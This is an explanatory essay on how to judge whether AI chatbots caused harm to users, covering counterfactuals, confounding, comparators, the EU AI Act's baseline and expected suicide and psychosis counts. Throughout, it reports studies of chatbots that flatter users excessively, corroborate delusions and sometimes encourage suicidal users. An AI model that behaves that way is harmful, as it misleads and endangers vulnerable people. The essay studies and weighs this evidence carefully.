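# How to tell whether an AI chatbot caused harm to its users: baselines, comparisons and evidence

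## What it means to say that a chatbot caused harm

An AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that converses in ordinary language using a large language model, a system that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text. People use chatbots for work and information, and many also use them for company or emotional support. Relatives, clinicians and journalists have described users who died by suicide, became delusional or withdrew from other people after long conversations with a chatbot. These accounts leave open whether the chatbot caused the harm or whether the same thing would have happened to the same person anyway.

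Danish psychiatrists led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have made them worse. In their article, the psychiatrists wrote that they did not know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same patients without the chatbot. They could not have learned this from clinical notes, which record only what happened.

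### Two outcomes, one of them missing

*Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, traces the counterfactual idea of a cause at least as far back as the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Statisticians have since given the idea a notation, in which Y is an outcome, such as whether a person has a psychotic episode within a year. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the chatbot and Y(0) without it. The chatbot affects that person if the two differ, and the size of the effect is Y(1) − Y(0).

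We can observe Y(1), the outcome with the chatbot, only for someone who uses it, and Y(0), the outcome without it, only for someone who doesn't. No one can therefore observe an effect in a single individual. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* calls this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", an idea that comes from the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin. Even a complete chat log does not solve the problem, because it doesn't show what would have happened to the user without the chatbot.

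For an outcome that either happens or does not, people fall into four types.

| Type | With the chatbot, Y(1) | Without it, Y(0) | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | Ill | Well | One case caused |
| Ill anyway | Ill | Ill | None |
| Protected | Well | Ill | One case prevented |
| Well anyway | Well | Well | None |

Suppose that 10,000 people use a chatbot for a year. Of these, 30 are harmed, meaning they become ill but would have stayed well without it, 50 would have become ill anyway, 20 are protected from an illness they would otherwise have had, and 9,900 would have stayed well either way. Investigators find 80 ill users but cannot tell from the illness itself which 30 the chatbot harmed. The 20 protected users look like the other 9,900 who stayed well, and nobody files a report about them. Without the chatbot, 70 people would have become ill, so the average effect is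 10 extra cases per 10,000 users. Blaming the chatbot for all 80 cases would be wrong in 50 of them. Concluding from the average effect that it harmed only 10 people would miss 20 of the 30 it harmed.

The size of the effect also depends on how one defines the outcome, Y. Karthik Sarma, a resident in psychiatry at the University of California, San Francisco, suggested in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that some patients might have had an episode regardless, but that the chatbot made it worse or brought it on earlier. For such a patient, the effect is zero if Y is ever having an episode, but it could be large if Y is having one before June or the number of days in hospital.

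John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, and two co-authors have sorted the reported cases of so-called AI psychosis into four types that fit this scheme. The chatbot can be a catalyst, which sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it; an amplifier of an existing illness; a co-author of a story that leads the user into risky acts; or merely the object of a delusion. Torous illustrated the last type in Harvard University's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) with a person already developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that the chatbot has supernatural powers. He said this person would probably still develop schizophrenia without the chatbot, in which case Y(1) equals Y(0).

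Torous considers true catalyst cases very rare, partly because patients do not arrive at hospitals saying that AI made them ill. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because psychotic patients may not volunteer the information and clinicians may not ask for it. The Danish clinicians, for example, did not ask about chatbots systematically.

A cause in this sense need not be the only or main cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors in the patient's psychosis, but not the primary cause. Calling a cause "primary" ranks it above the others, which the potential-outcomes definition does not do. If a patient deteriorates only because a drug and a chatbot act together, removing either would have prevented the deterioration, so both are causes.

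The phrase "without the chatbot" is still vague because it leaves the alternative unspecified. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* defines an effect only for one treatment compared with a stated alternative. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin points out that an apparent harm can become a benefit when the chatbot is compared with a different alternative.

### Why other people are a poor substitute

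Investigators cannot observe a user's Y(0), the outcome that user would have had without the chatbot, so they estimate it from other people, usually people who do not use chatbots. The estimate is sound if the two groups would have had similar outcomes without chatbots, but often they would not have.

Confounding occurs when something else affects both chatbot use and the outcome, distorting the comparison between them. For example, a student who cannot sleep may talk to a chatbot at three in the morning, and the lost sleep also makes the student more likely to become manic. Age is another confounder. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, notes that the early stage of many schizophrenia-spectrum disorders falls in adolescence and early adulthood, which are also the years of heaviest AI use. A comparison of users with non-users that did not adjust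 for age would therefore find more new psychosis among users even if chatbots had no effect.

Whether an analyst should adjust for poor sleep depends largely on whether it began before or after the chatbot use. In another of Torous's examples, a patient who has been managing an illness well starts a romance with a chatbot, stays up all night with it, and gets worse. The lost sleep is part of how the chatbot does harm, so comparing only people who slept equally badly would remove a real effect along with the confounding.

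In reverse causation, worsening distress leads to more chatbot use. For example, a person entering a manic episode begins to send hundreds of messages a night. Sarma compared this to a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania but don't contribute to it.

Causation can run in both directions in the same person. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies, which then strengthen those beliefs. In a simulation of this loop, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot, over conversations of ten turns. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. No human took part, so the simulation shows how that model adapts to paranoid language but not how a patient would respond. Still,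 proof of reverse causation would not rule out harm from the chatbot, because the chatbot could worsen an illness that came first.

The remaining problem is selection by outcome, in which investigators collect cases because harm occurred and so leave out people who used a chatbot and stayed well. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports collected this way. People reporting on behalf of someone else had to answer the question "What is the type of harm caused?", which presupposes a causal link that nobody had yet examined. Such reports can show what the episodes look like and which features recur. Because they leave out unharmed users, they cannot be used to estimate how often harm occurs, or to establish that a recurring feature, such as a belief that the AI is conscious, is more common among harmed users than among others.

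### Four claims that people run together

Headlines about chatbot harm tend to merge four claims: that a person was using a chatbot, that the chatbot behaved badly, that chatbots can cause this kind of harm, and that the chatbot did cause it in this person. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the next.

Presence is the easiest to establish. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reported on a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The chatbot was clearly present. Causation depends on whether she would otherwise have spoken to one of those people or to nobody, which we cannot tell just from knowing that the conversations took place.

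*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, sets a stricter standard for attributing a regretted action to the AI. A user who writes that they sent the email the AI drafted and that it backfired meets the standard, but one who only mentions a terrible decision last week does not. The standard still relies on the user's own account of why they acted, and a person who regrets an email might have sent much the same one without the AI.

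A claim that a chatbot behaved badly is about its replies. Researchers can study what affects those replies by rerunning a conversation from the same point, which they can't do with a patient. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used this method and found that replacing one worrying reply with a safer one made the chatbot's next reply score as less worrying too. This is good causal evidence about text, but the study scored only the chatbot's messages and did not measure anyone's health.

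Much of the literature has this limit. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, describes tests in which chatbots answered mental health queries inappropriately by clinical standards, and studies in which dependent use correlated with symptoms. Morrin et al. (2026) argue that researchers cannot judge safety from transcripts alone, because people in very different states of mind can write similar things, and because real-world harm does not rise in proportion to the disturbance a person expresses. They want researchers to track what happens to people afterwards, including how they sleep and how certain they are of their beliefs.

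The remaining two claims are known in law and epidemiology as general and individual causation. General causation means that chatbot use can cause a given kind of harm. Individual causation, which American courts call specific causation, means that it caused the harm in a particular person. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for judges, explains that epidemiology addresses general causation because it studies groups. Whether chatbots can cause psychosis remains open. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the reports so far can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen it.

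Logically, one true case of harm would be enough to show that such harm is possible. In practice, people usually need to know that harm is possible before they can identify a case, because a doctor or a court that does not know whether an agent can cause a disease has little basis for saying that it did. Official findings are sometimes made before the general question is settled. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, recall the London inquest into the death of Molly Russell, aged 14, which found that she died by suicide from "depression and the negative effects of online content" while scientists were still debating whether such technologies harm people at all.

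*AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is an entry in an incident database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, whose text an AI system generated, cites the Danish study as evidence that harm has occurred and says chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. But the Danish researchers had stressed that they documented no direct causal relationship.

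### Cause and blame

Fault and causation can each occur without the other. A driver who runs a red light has done wrong even if they hit nobody. Similarly, suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to act on those thoughts, but the user closes the window, calls a friend and recovers. Y(1) and Y(0) are the same, but the company may still have released an unsafe product, and a regulator could reasonably penalise it.

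A chatbot can also cause harm without being obviously at fault. Sarma described a colleague's patient who worries about her health and asks ChatGPT the same question about an ache twenty times a day. Each time, it sensibly answers that the ache sounds normal but that she should call a doctor if certain more serious things happen. A reviewer would be satisfied with any single reply, but getting twenty a day may deepen her anxiety, and no person is there to notice the pattern.

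In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that a company's moral responsibility for a harm depends on whether it could foresee the harm and had enough control to prevent it. The company need not have intended the harm. An AI company carries more responsibility than a novelist, who loses control of a book on publication, because it can monitor conversations and change its product after release. They accept that some risks are truly unpredictable. On their account, the company's responsibility in the anxious patient's case could increase over time, because once clinicians have described the pattern, a company that can count repeated questions has less excuse for missing it. Their argument is about who is responsible for a harm that chatbot use has led to, so it does not help establish whether chatbot use led to the harm.

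Ordinary people also distinguish between cause and blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants, on average, rated an AI system higher than a human as a cause (73 against 60) but blamed the two about equally (65 against 62). The pattern shifted considerably between versions of the scenario, so the averages don't show how people always judge.

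A law can require both a type of conduct and a counterfactual effect. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that lead people to take a decision "they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Applying the quoted phrase requires comparing a person's decision with the one they would have made under other circumstances, but Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies those circumstances.

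### Who should have to prove what

Some people want causal evidence before anyone assigns blame. Torous warns that press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical facts, and that labelling every case involving AI "AI psychosis" obscures the cases in which a chatbot did make someone ill. Voinea and colleagues cite harsher critics who see a moral panic and opportunistic lawyers. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users report benefits, including fewer suicidal thoughts, which a mistaken restriction would take away. Such a restriction would harm the people the table calls protected without helping those who would have been ill anyway.

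Others answer that serious case reports justify precautions before the causal evidence arrives. A commentary in Stuff (2026) acknowledges that no reliable estimate exists of how often AI-related harms occur, but notes that the thalidomide disaster also came to light through initial reports of birth defects, before formal epidemiological studies. The precedent is real, but it somewhat overstates how much case reports can show. The limb defects that thalidomide caused were otherwise very rare, so even a small cluster suggested a common cause. Suicide and psychosis are far more common, and a large enough population of users will include many cases even if chatbots cause none of them.

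Orben and Matias have a stronger argument, because it concerns who controls the evidence. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, they argue that technology companies underfund safety research and obstruct access to data, so independent scientists cannot produce causal evidence in time, and the companies then cite its absence to resist regulation. They propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence" for starting to test protective measures, with a lower threshold for companies that obstruct research or hide their own safety tests. Ravi Iyer, a technology psychologist, went further, telling British MPs that social media companies should bear the burden of proof for safer features, according to Computer Weekly's *Platforms must shoulder burden of proof for social media design*. Østergaard says that a causal link is difficult to prove, but that enough is known to urge caution in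 people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder and to stop leaving safety to the companies' own judgement.

Specifying the decision at stake resolves part of the disagreement. Let p be the probability that some feature of a chatbot causes harm, H the harm that a precaution would prevent if it does, and B the burden of the precaution, including any help that users lose. The precaution is worth taking when p × H is greater than B, or when p is greater than B divided by H. A prompt to take a break during a very long night-time conversation imposes little burden, so a modest p may justify it. Barring everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis from chatbots would need a much higher p because it could impose a large burden, since some of the Danish patients used them to cope with loneliness. Whether a company caused a particular death depends on what happened, however small the burden of a precaution.

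The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill addressed both concerns in a 1965 lecture. *A path forward in the debate over health impacts* quotes his advice that scientists should reach a judgement on the evidence that is "utterly independent of what hangs upon it". Rosner (2015) quotes his warning that the incompleteness of science gives no one "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have". The first passage is advice about estimating p, and the second is about acting on it. People still disagree about how large p, H and C are, and about who should pay to find out.

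To find out whether a chatbot caused harm, investigators first state which outcome they are claiming it caused, in which people and over what period. They then choose a comparator, the alternative they will compare chatbot use against. Next, they use the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in a population whatever its cause, to work out the expected count, the number of cases to expect among users if the chatbot has no effect. They can then compare groups, or periods in the same people's lives, to test whether chatbot use changes that number. A clinician, or a court hearing a lawsuit, can't say much about an individual case without those results. Nearly every step requires records of who used which chatbot, when and how, and the companies hold most of those records.

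## What would distressed users have done otherwise

Whether a chatbot helped or harmed a distressed user depends on what the user would have done otherwise. Suppose someone feels hopeless at midnight, and that on a scale from 0 to 10 their distress the next morning would be 5 after talking to a chatbot, 7 after a night alone and 3 after calling a friend. The chatbot lowers their distress by 2 points if they would otherwise have spent the night alone, but raises it by 2 points if they would otherwise have called the friend.

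Tappin, who studies political persuasion, makes this the main argument of a 2026 essay. He thinks no comparator is correct for every purpose, but that anyone who wants to know what chatbots do to individuals and society has to compare them with whatever people would have been doing otherwise. He likens chatbots to new drugs, which researchers usually test against the existing treatment because patients would otherwise have had it. The same drug can look helpful against a placebo and useless or harmful against that treatment. He says headline writers and policymakers keep overlooking the need for this comparison, though he does not claim the idea is new. The best-known experiments mostly compared chatbots with something other than what people would otherwise have done.

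### Flattery compared with condemnation

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues concluded in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026) that it is prevalent and harmful.

To show that sycophancy is prevalent, the researchers compared the answers of 11 models with human answers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The humans were strangers to the people they advised, mainly Reddit users and professional advice columnists. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models affirmed the writer in 51% of cases and the humans in none, because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They got similar results with paid online workers as the baseline, but those are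 strangers too. Friends hear one side of the story and have reasons to be kind, and Tappin suspects that they may flatter more than chatbots do, though he has no data on it.

In the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues set out to show that sycophancy is harmful by having 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". After eight rounds, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, than people who had talked to the condemning version. Because the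 experiment had no neutral version, it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from condemnation. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, made a neutral version of a sycophantic AI by running each reply through the model again to remove affirming language. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no assigned AI. Those with the sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social life than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). This comparison gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of flattery, but because both groups talked to an AI, it doesn't show whether either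 would have been better off talking to someone else.

One of the Science experiments comes a little closer to comparing a chatbot with a friend. Participants read a reply to an imagined conflict, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written it and others that an AI had. The flattering reply made both groups surer of themselves by about the same amount. If a real friend would have flattered the user just as much, the chatbot's effect compared with that friend could be close to zero. But reading a message labelled as human-written is a weak substitute for talking to a friend. Cheng told Daniel (2026), an NPR reporter, that her biggest recommendation was not to let AI replace conversations people would otherwise have with one another. That may well be good advice, but her experiments did not include such conversations.

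### Loneliness compared with a stranger, a video and silence

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot with several alternatives. Participants spent 15 minutes chatting with a GPT-3 chatbot, chatting with a stranger online, using YouTube or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness before and after. The last column below subtracts each alternative's change from the chatbot's, so a negative number favours the chatbot.

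| Activity | Before | After | Change | Chatbot compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.76 | |
| Stranger | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.11 | +0.35 |
| YouTube | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.07 | −3.69 |
| Nothing | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.91 | −11.67 |

The chatbot looks very helpful compared with doing nothing, but no better than a stranger. The exact figures aren't very reliable, because the groups had only 37 to 58 people and started nearly ten points apart, although random assignment should have made them similar. The researchers also excluded 305 of 601 recruits, most of them for misreporting afterwards what the survey had asked. Tappin warns that excluding people for answers they give after the experiment can bias the result, though the researchers report that their findings held when they included these people. The software also removed people from the stranger group if it couldn't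 match them with a stranger within a minute.

In a week-long experiment with GPT-4, loneliness fell by about six points on average during each daily chat. On four of the seven days, loneliness after the chat was clearly lower than in a group that only filled in a survey. Loneliness in that group also fell gradually over the week. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the reductions as momentary.

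Studies comparing chatbots with journaling have produced conflicting results on loneliness. Tappin reports that in the published experiments GPT-4 lowered loneliness more than a journaling exercise did. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, though it left students in a less negative mood than journaling did.

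The results may conflict largely because the experiments took their measurements at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt straight after a chat, while the student trial compared loneliness before it began with loneliness on day 15. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student trial, told 404 Media that people do feel better if you ask them right after the interaction. Talking to a chatbot could therefore be as good as talking to a stranger over 15 minutes but worse over two weeks. Neither experiment tested an evening with a close friend, which is the alternative that matters for many users.

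### Therapy compared with a waiting list

Dartmouth researchers built the chatbot Therabot to treat mental illness. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, 106 of them used Therabot for four weeks and 104 went on a waiting list. For all three conditions, symptoms improved significantly more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group.

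People on a waiting list know that they could be getting help and aren't, and Tappin cites research suggesting that this can make them worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Therabot users improve by 6 points and people on the list get 2 points worse because they are waiting. The trial would show a benefit of 8 points, but a comparison with people who had never heard of Therabot, and who stayed the same, would show a benefit of only 6. But therapists are scarce, and for some patients the alternative is months of waiting.

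Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree comparable to working with a mental health professional. This finding describes how participants rated the relationship. The trial had no group that saw a therapist, so it did not test whether Therabot works as well as one.

Some trials do include a human therapist. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* describes one in China that compared a GPT-3.5 chatbot with people delivering the same kind of therapy online. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers made the chatbot available only at scheduled session times. But this removed one of the main differences between a chatbot and a therapist, which is that users can reach a chatbot at three in the morning, when the realistic alternative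 is probably not a therapist.

Averaging the results of many trials does not solve the problem. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of research on university students, found that trials compared chatbots with alternatives ranging from waiting lists and leaflets to other chatbots. An average over such trials estimates the effect of chatbots relative to a mixture of alternatives that no student actually faced.

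### What a person in crisis could turn to

Someone in crisis could turn to a friend or relative, a clinician, a crisis line, a web search or an online forum, or to nobody. A friend may listen well or may panic. A clinician can assess the danger but may have no appointment free. In Stokel-Walker's *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, the psychologist Laura Vowels says that two years is a long time in the life of a 12-year-old waiting for care. A web search may bring up a crisis line or a page that makes things worse. Some forums offer the company of people who have been through the same thing, but others encourage self-harm, and even a mediocre chatbot could protect someone who would otherwise have turned to one of those.

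The alternative also depends on the time of day. A user who would call her sister at noon might have nobody to call at midnight, so the same chatbot could be harmful to her at one time and helpful at another.

People also don't always choose one source of help over another. OpenAI says that ChatGPT should refer British users who express suicidal intent to the Samaritans, a crisis line, though it admits that its systems have not always behaved as intended. The chatbot leads the user to the crisis line when the referral works, but when it fails, the chatbot may have taken up time in which the user would have called unprompted.

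The experiments offer little guidance about people in this state. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* points out that most trials of therapy chatbots concentrate on mild to moderate depression and anxiety, and often exclude people with severe or high-risk conditions. Cheng and colleagues asked about fairly low-stakes conflicts to spare participants distress. These precautions are sensible, but they leave the comparison least studied among the people whom a mistake would harm most.

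### What chatbots replace

Surveys come closest to measuring what chatbots replace. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talk to AI instead of humans for "serious conversations". This wording addresses replacement, but the answers don't show which humans the teenagers had in mind, or whether they would otherwise have talked to anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues cite other surveys, which found that 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. Those figures measure use, and a person can use a chatbot without it replacing anything.

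Interviews give more detail about fewer people. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, many users said they had turned to a chatbot because therapy was unavailable, too expensive or no help to them. A therapist is the wrong comparison for these users. A 60-year-old American, by contrast, used a chatbot called Pi to prepare for his therapy sessions and said it had helped him seek therapy. Comparing Pi with therapy in his case would treat therapy as an alternative to Pi, when it was partly a result of using it.

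Experiments can test directly whether talking to an AI makes people less inclined to talk to others. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' shorter studies, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those with the sycophantic AI felt about a quarter of a standard deviation more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough, and expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand. In the three-week study, however, people with the sycophantic AI spent no less time with others than people with the neutral one. Perhaps chatbots replace difficult conversations with other people without reducing the time people spend together, in which case a study that measured only hours would miss the change.

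Records of online behavior do not depend on people's memories. *The impact of LLM adoption on online user behavior* used a panel of American computer users to study 2,041 people who began using chatbots regularly between November 2022 and October 2023, and found that their web searches fell gradually after they did. But the panel recorded only desktop browsing, so it could not show whether someone stopped phoning a sister or made fewer appointments with a therapist. The fall in total searches also does not show whether people searched less for help or only for things like recipes.

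Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on what social media displaced, such as time-use diaries and brief questions sent to people's phones during the day. If a question arrived just as a conversation ended, users wouldn't have to recall the conversation weeks later, but they would still have to guess what they would have done without the chatbot. Researchers could instead ask people to give up chatbots for a while and observe what they do, although people who have agreed to abstain for a study may not act like people who never had a chatbot.

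Without such data, it's hard to say which users gain most. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, noted that students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might help isolated users such as the elderly more. That follows if they would otherwise be alone. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that among people with small social networks, heavy chatbot use was associated with lower well-being. Reverse causation could explain that correlation, so Dunn may still be right, but it isn't safe to assume that people with few alternatives must benefit.

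### An average benefit with many people harmed

Suppose researchers had good data on what each user of a chatbot would otherwise have done, and on how the chatbot changes distress compared with that alternative. In this invented example, a minus sign means less distress.

| The user would otherwise have | Share of users | Effect of the chatbot | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| been alone | 50% | −2 | −1.0 |
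| read a forum | 30% | −1 | −0.3 |
| talked to a friend | 20% | +4 | +0.8 |
| All users | 100% | | −0.5 |

The chatbot lowers distress by half a point on average, but it leaves a fifth of its users 4 points worse off, the largest effect in the table. A company could truthfully report the average improvement, and a journalist who interviewed only that fifth could truthfully report that the chatbot had hurt every one of them. The effects in the rows are averages too, so some of the users who would otherwise have been alone may also be worse off.

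The average effect depends heavily on the share of users who would have chosen each alternative. If 29% would otherwise have talked to a friend, with the rest divided between solitude and forums in the same proportion as before, the average effect would be about zero. At 35%, the chatbot would be harmful on average. A survey error of ten percentage points in this share could reverse the sign of the estimated average effect, even if every experiment behind the table was perfect.

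### Choosing a comparator to fit the decision

A school that is thinking of blocking chatbots needs to compare how pupils would fare with a chatbot with how they would fare without one, given the whole mix of things they would do instead. The table above uses the right kind of calculation for this.

When a company is deciding whether to release a model or a safer version of it, the comparator is the safer version. What users would do without any chatbot doesn't affect this comparison, as long as they would use either version. The trials by Ibrahim and colleagues fit this decision, as does an experiment in which De Freitas and colleagues gave GPT-4 three sets of instructions and had 1,381 people each talk to one of the resulting chatbots. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, a businesslike assistant lowered it by 2.1, and a chatbot that could do little more than arithmetic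 and grammar had no clear effect. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports a trial of Woebot, a self-help chatbot, in which 81 people used a version with generative AI and 79 used one that followed fixed rules. This trial isolates the contribution of generative AI, but it can't show whether either version was better than not using Woebot.

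Someone reviewing a single conversation will want to compare one reply with a better reply to the same message. The scenario experiments in the Science article compared people's reactions to the replies as well as the replies themselves. In one experiment, participants who read a single flattering reply rated themselves about two points more in the right than those who read a critical one, roughly twice the difference found in the live conversations. These participants were imagining themselves in someone else's quarrel, so the effects of single replies may not carry over to a long conversation about the user's own life.

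A chatbot might leave most users better off than they would be without one, yet be clearly worse than another version the company could have released. Many people would say that the company should then answer for the difference, regardless of the average benefit. We don't excuse a hospital for failing to wash its instruments because its patients do better than people with no hospital. On this view, Tappin's comparator is right for judging how chatbots affect society but not for judging a company, because the company chooses which model to release and has no say in whether its users have friends.

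Suppose that the chatbot in the invented table were redesigned to ask users whether they had somebody to talk to, and that everyone with a friend to call then called the friend. The chatbot's effect on those users would go from +4 to zero, and the average effect on all users from −0.5 to −1.3. The original chatbot would still be better on average than no chatbot, but it would leave distress an average of 0.8 points higher than the redesign would. All of that difference would come from the fifth of users who had a friend to call.

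It is hard to show that a safer design is feasible and would be safer in use. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their AIs, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. If a company makes its chatbot less agreeable, some users may leave for a more flattering competitor, and others may be left with nobody to turn to. Vowels has a similar worry about rules that would stop chatbots from engaging with anyone in distress, since health services are already overstretched. For users who leave, the comparator is whatever they turn to next, not the safer chatbot. The objection is therefore sound, but it requires evidence about how users respond to the redesign as well as evidence that its replies are better.

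### When everyone has a chatbot

Widespread chatbot use can also change the alternatives, which this section has so far treated as fixed. Tappin gives the example of a friend you would have called who is now busy with their own chatbot. Forums could lose the members who used to answer questions. The results on social satisfaction suggest that even a friend who is still available may come to seem less rewarding to someone used to constant agreement.

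This can make a chatbot look better without helping anyone. Suppose, in the invented table, that as chatbots spread, half of the users who would have talked to a friend no longer have one to talk to and would now be alone. The shares become 60% alone, 30% forum and 10% friend. If the effects in each row stay the same, the average benefit grows from 0.5 to 1.1 points, even though nobody feels any better than before. It grows because more users would otherwise be alone, which chatbots helped to cause.

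A researcher who takes the chatbot away from one person at a time measures how that person does with the alternatives available now, which mass adoption of chatbots may already have damaged. To measure that damage, researchers would have to compare whole friendship groups, schools or regions with more and less chatbot use. Because the two methods measure different things, a company and a critic could honestly cite different results.

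### A legal test without a stated baseline

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, in Article 5(1)(a), depends on what a person would otherwise have decided, but the Act does not define the baseline for that comparison. Tappin lists several possibilities: no AI at all, a different version of the same AI, or other sources of information and companionship.

Suppose a chatbot flatters a user's belief that her medication is poisoning her, and she stops taking it. She would have kept taking it if she had used no AI, or if the same chatbot had answered without flattery, so by either comparison the chatbot changed her decision. But if she would otherwise have spent the evening on a forum whose members shared her belief, she might have stopped anyway, in which case the chatbot made no difference.

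The chatbot should arguably be compared with the same chatbot minus the flattery, because the Act forbids a technique, and removing only that technique would show what it did. A company then could not defend itself by comparing its chatbot with the worst forum on the internet, and it would not have to answer for decisions that an honest version of the chatbot would also have led to. Regulators or courts may read the Act differently, and according to Tappin, the first major enforcement cases had not yet come by mid-2026. He puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover and notes that the ban applies even where the company meant no harm.

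## How many cases would be expected by chance

More than a billion people use AI chatbots. In any year, some of them would die by suicide or develop psychosis even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The expected count is the number of such cases:

expected count = number of users × base rate × time

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion "collective" weekly users, which could include users of other OpenAI products, but a Chinese news report from Sina, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), gives the same figure for ChatGPT alone. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 8.9 people in 100,000 died by suicide in 2021, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues,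 2019) pooled studies of people aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year.

| Outcome | Base rate per 100,000 a year | Expected in a year | Expected in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | about 9 | 108,000 | 296 |
| New psychosis | 26.6 | 319,000 | 875 |

Even if ChatGPT caused no suicides, a reporter who could trace every suicide among its users would therefore have nearly 300 to write about each day.

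Many accounts stress that the person was talking to the chatbot shortly before they died, which would also often happen by chance. Even if each weekly user opened ChatGPT on only one random day a week, about 15,000 of the 108,000 would die on a day when they had used it. Many people use it daily, so the real number would be higher.

The figure of 108,000 expected suicides assumes that ChatGPT had as many users all year as it had in September 2026. It had fewer earlier in the year, with 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, and 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News. The average over the year to September 2026 was a little under a billion, which gives about 87,000 expected suicides.

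### Adjusting for age, sex and country

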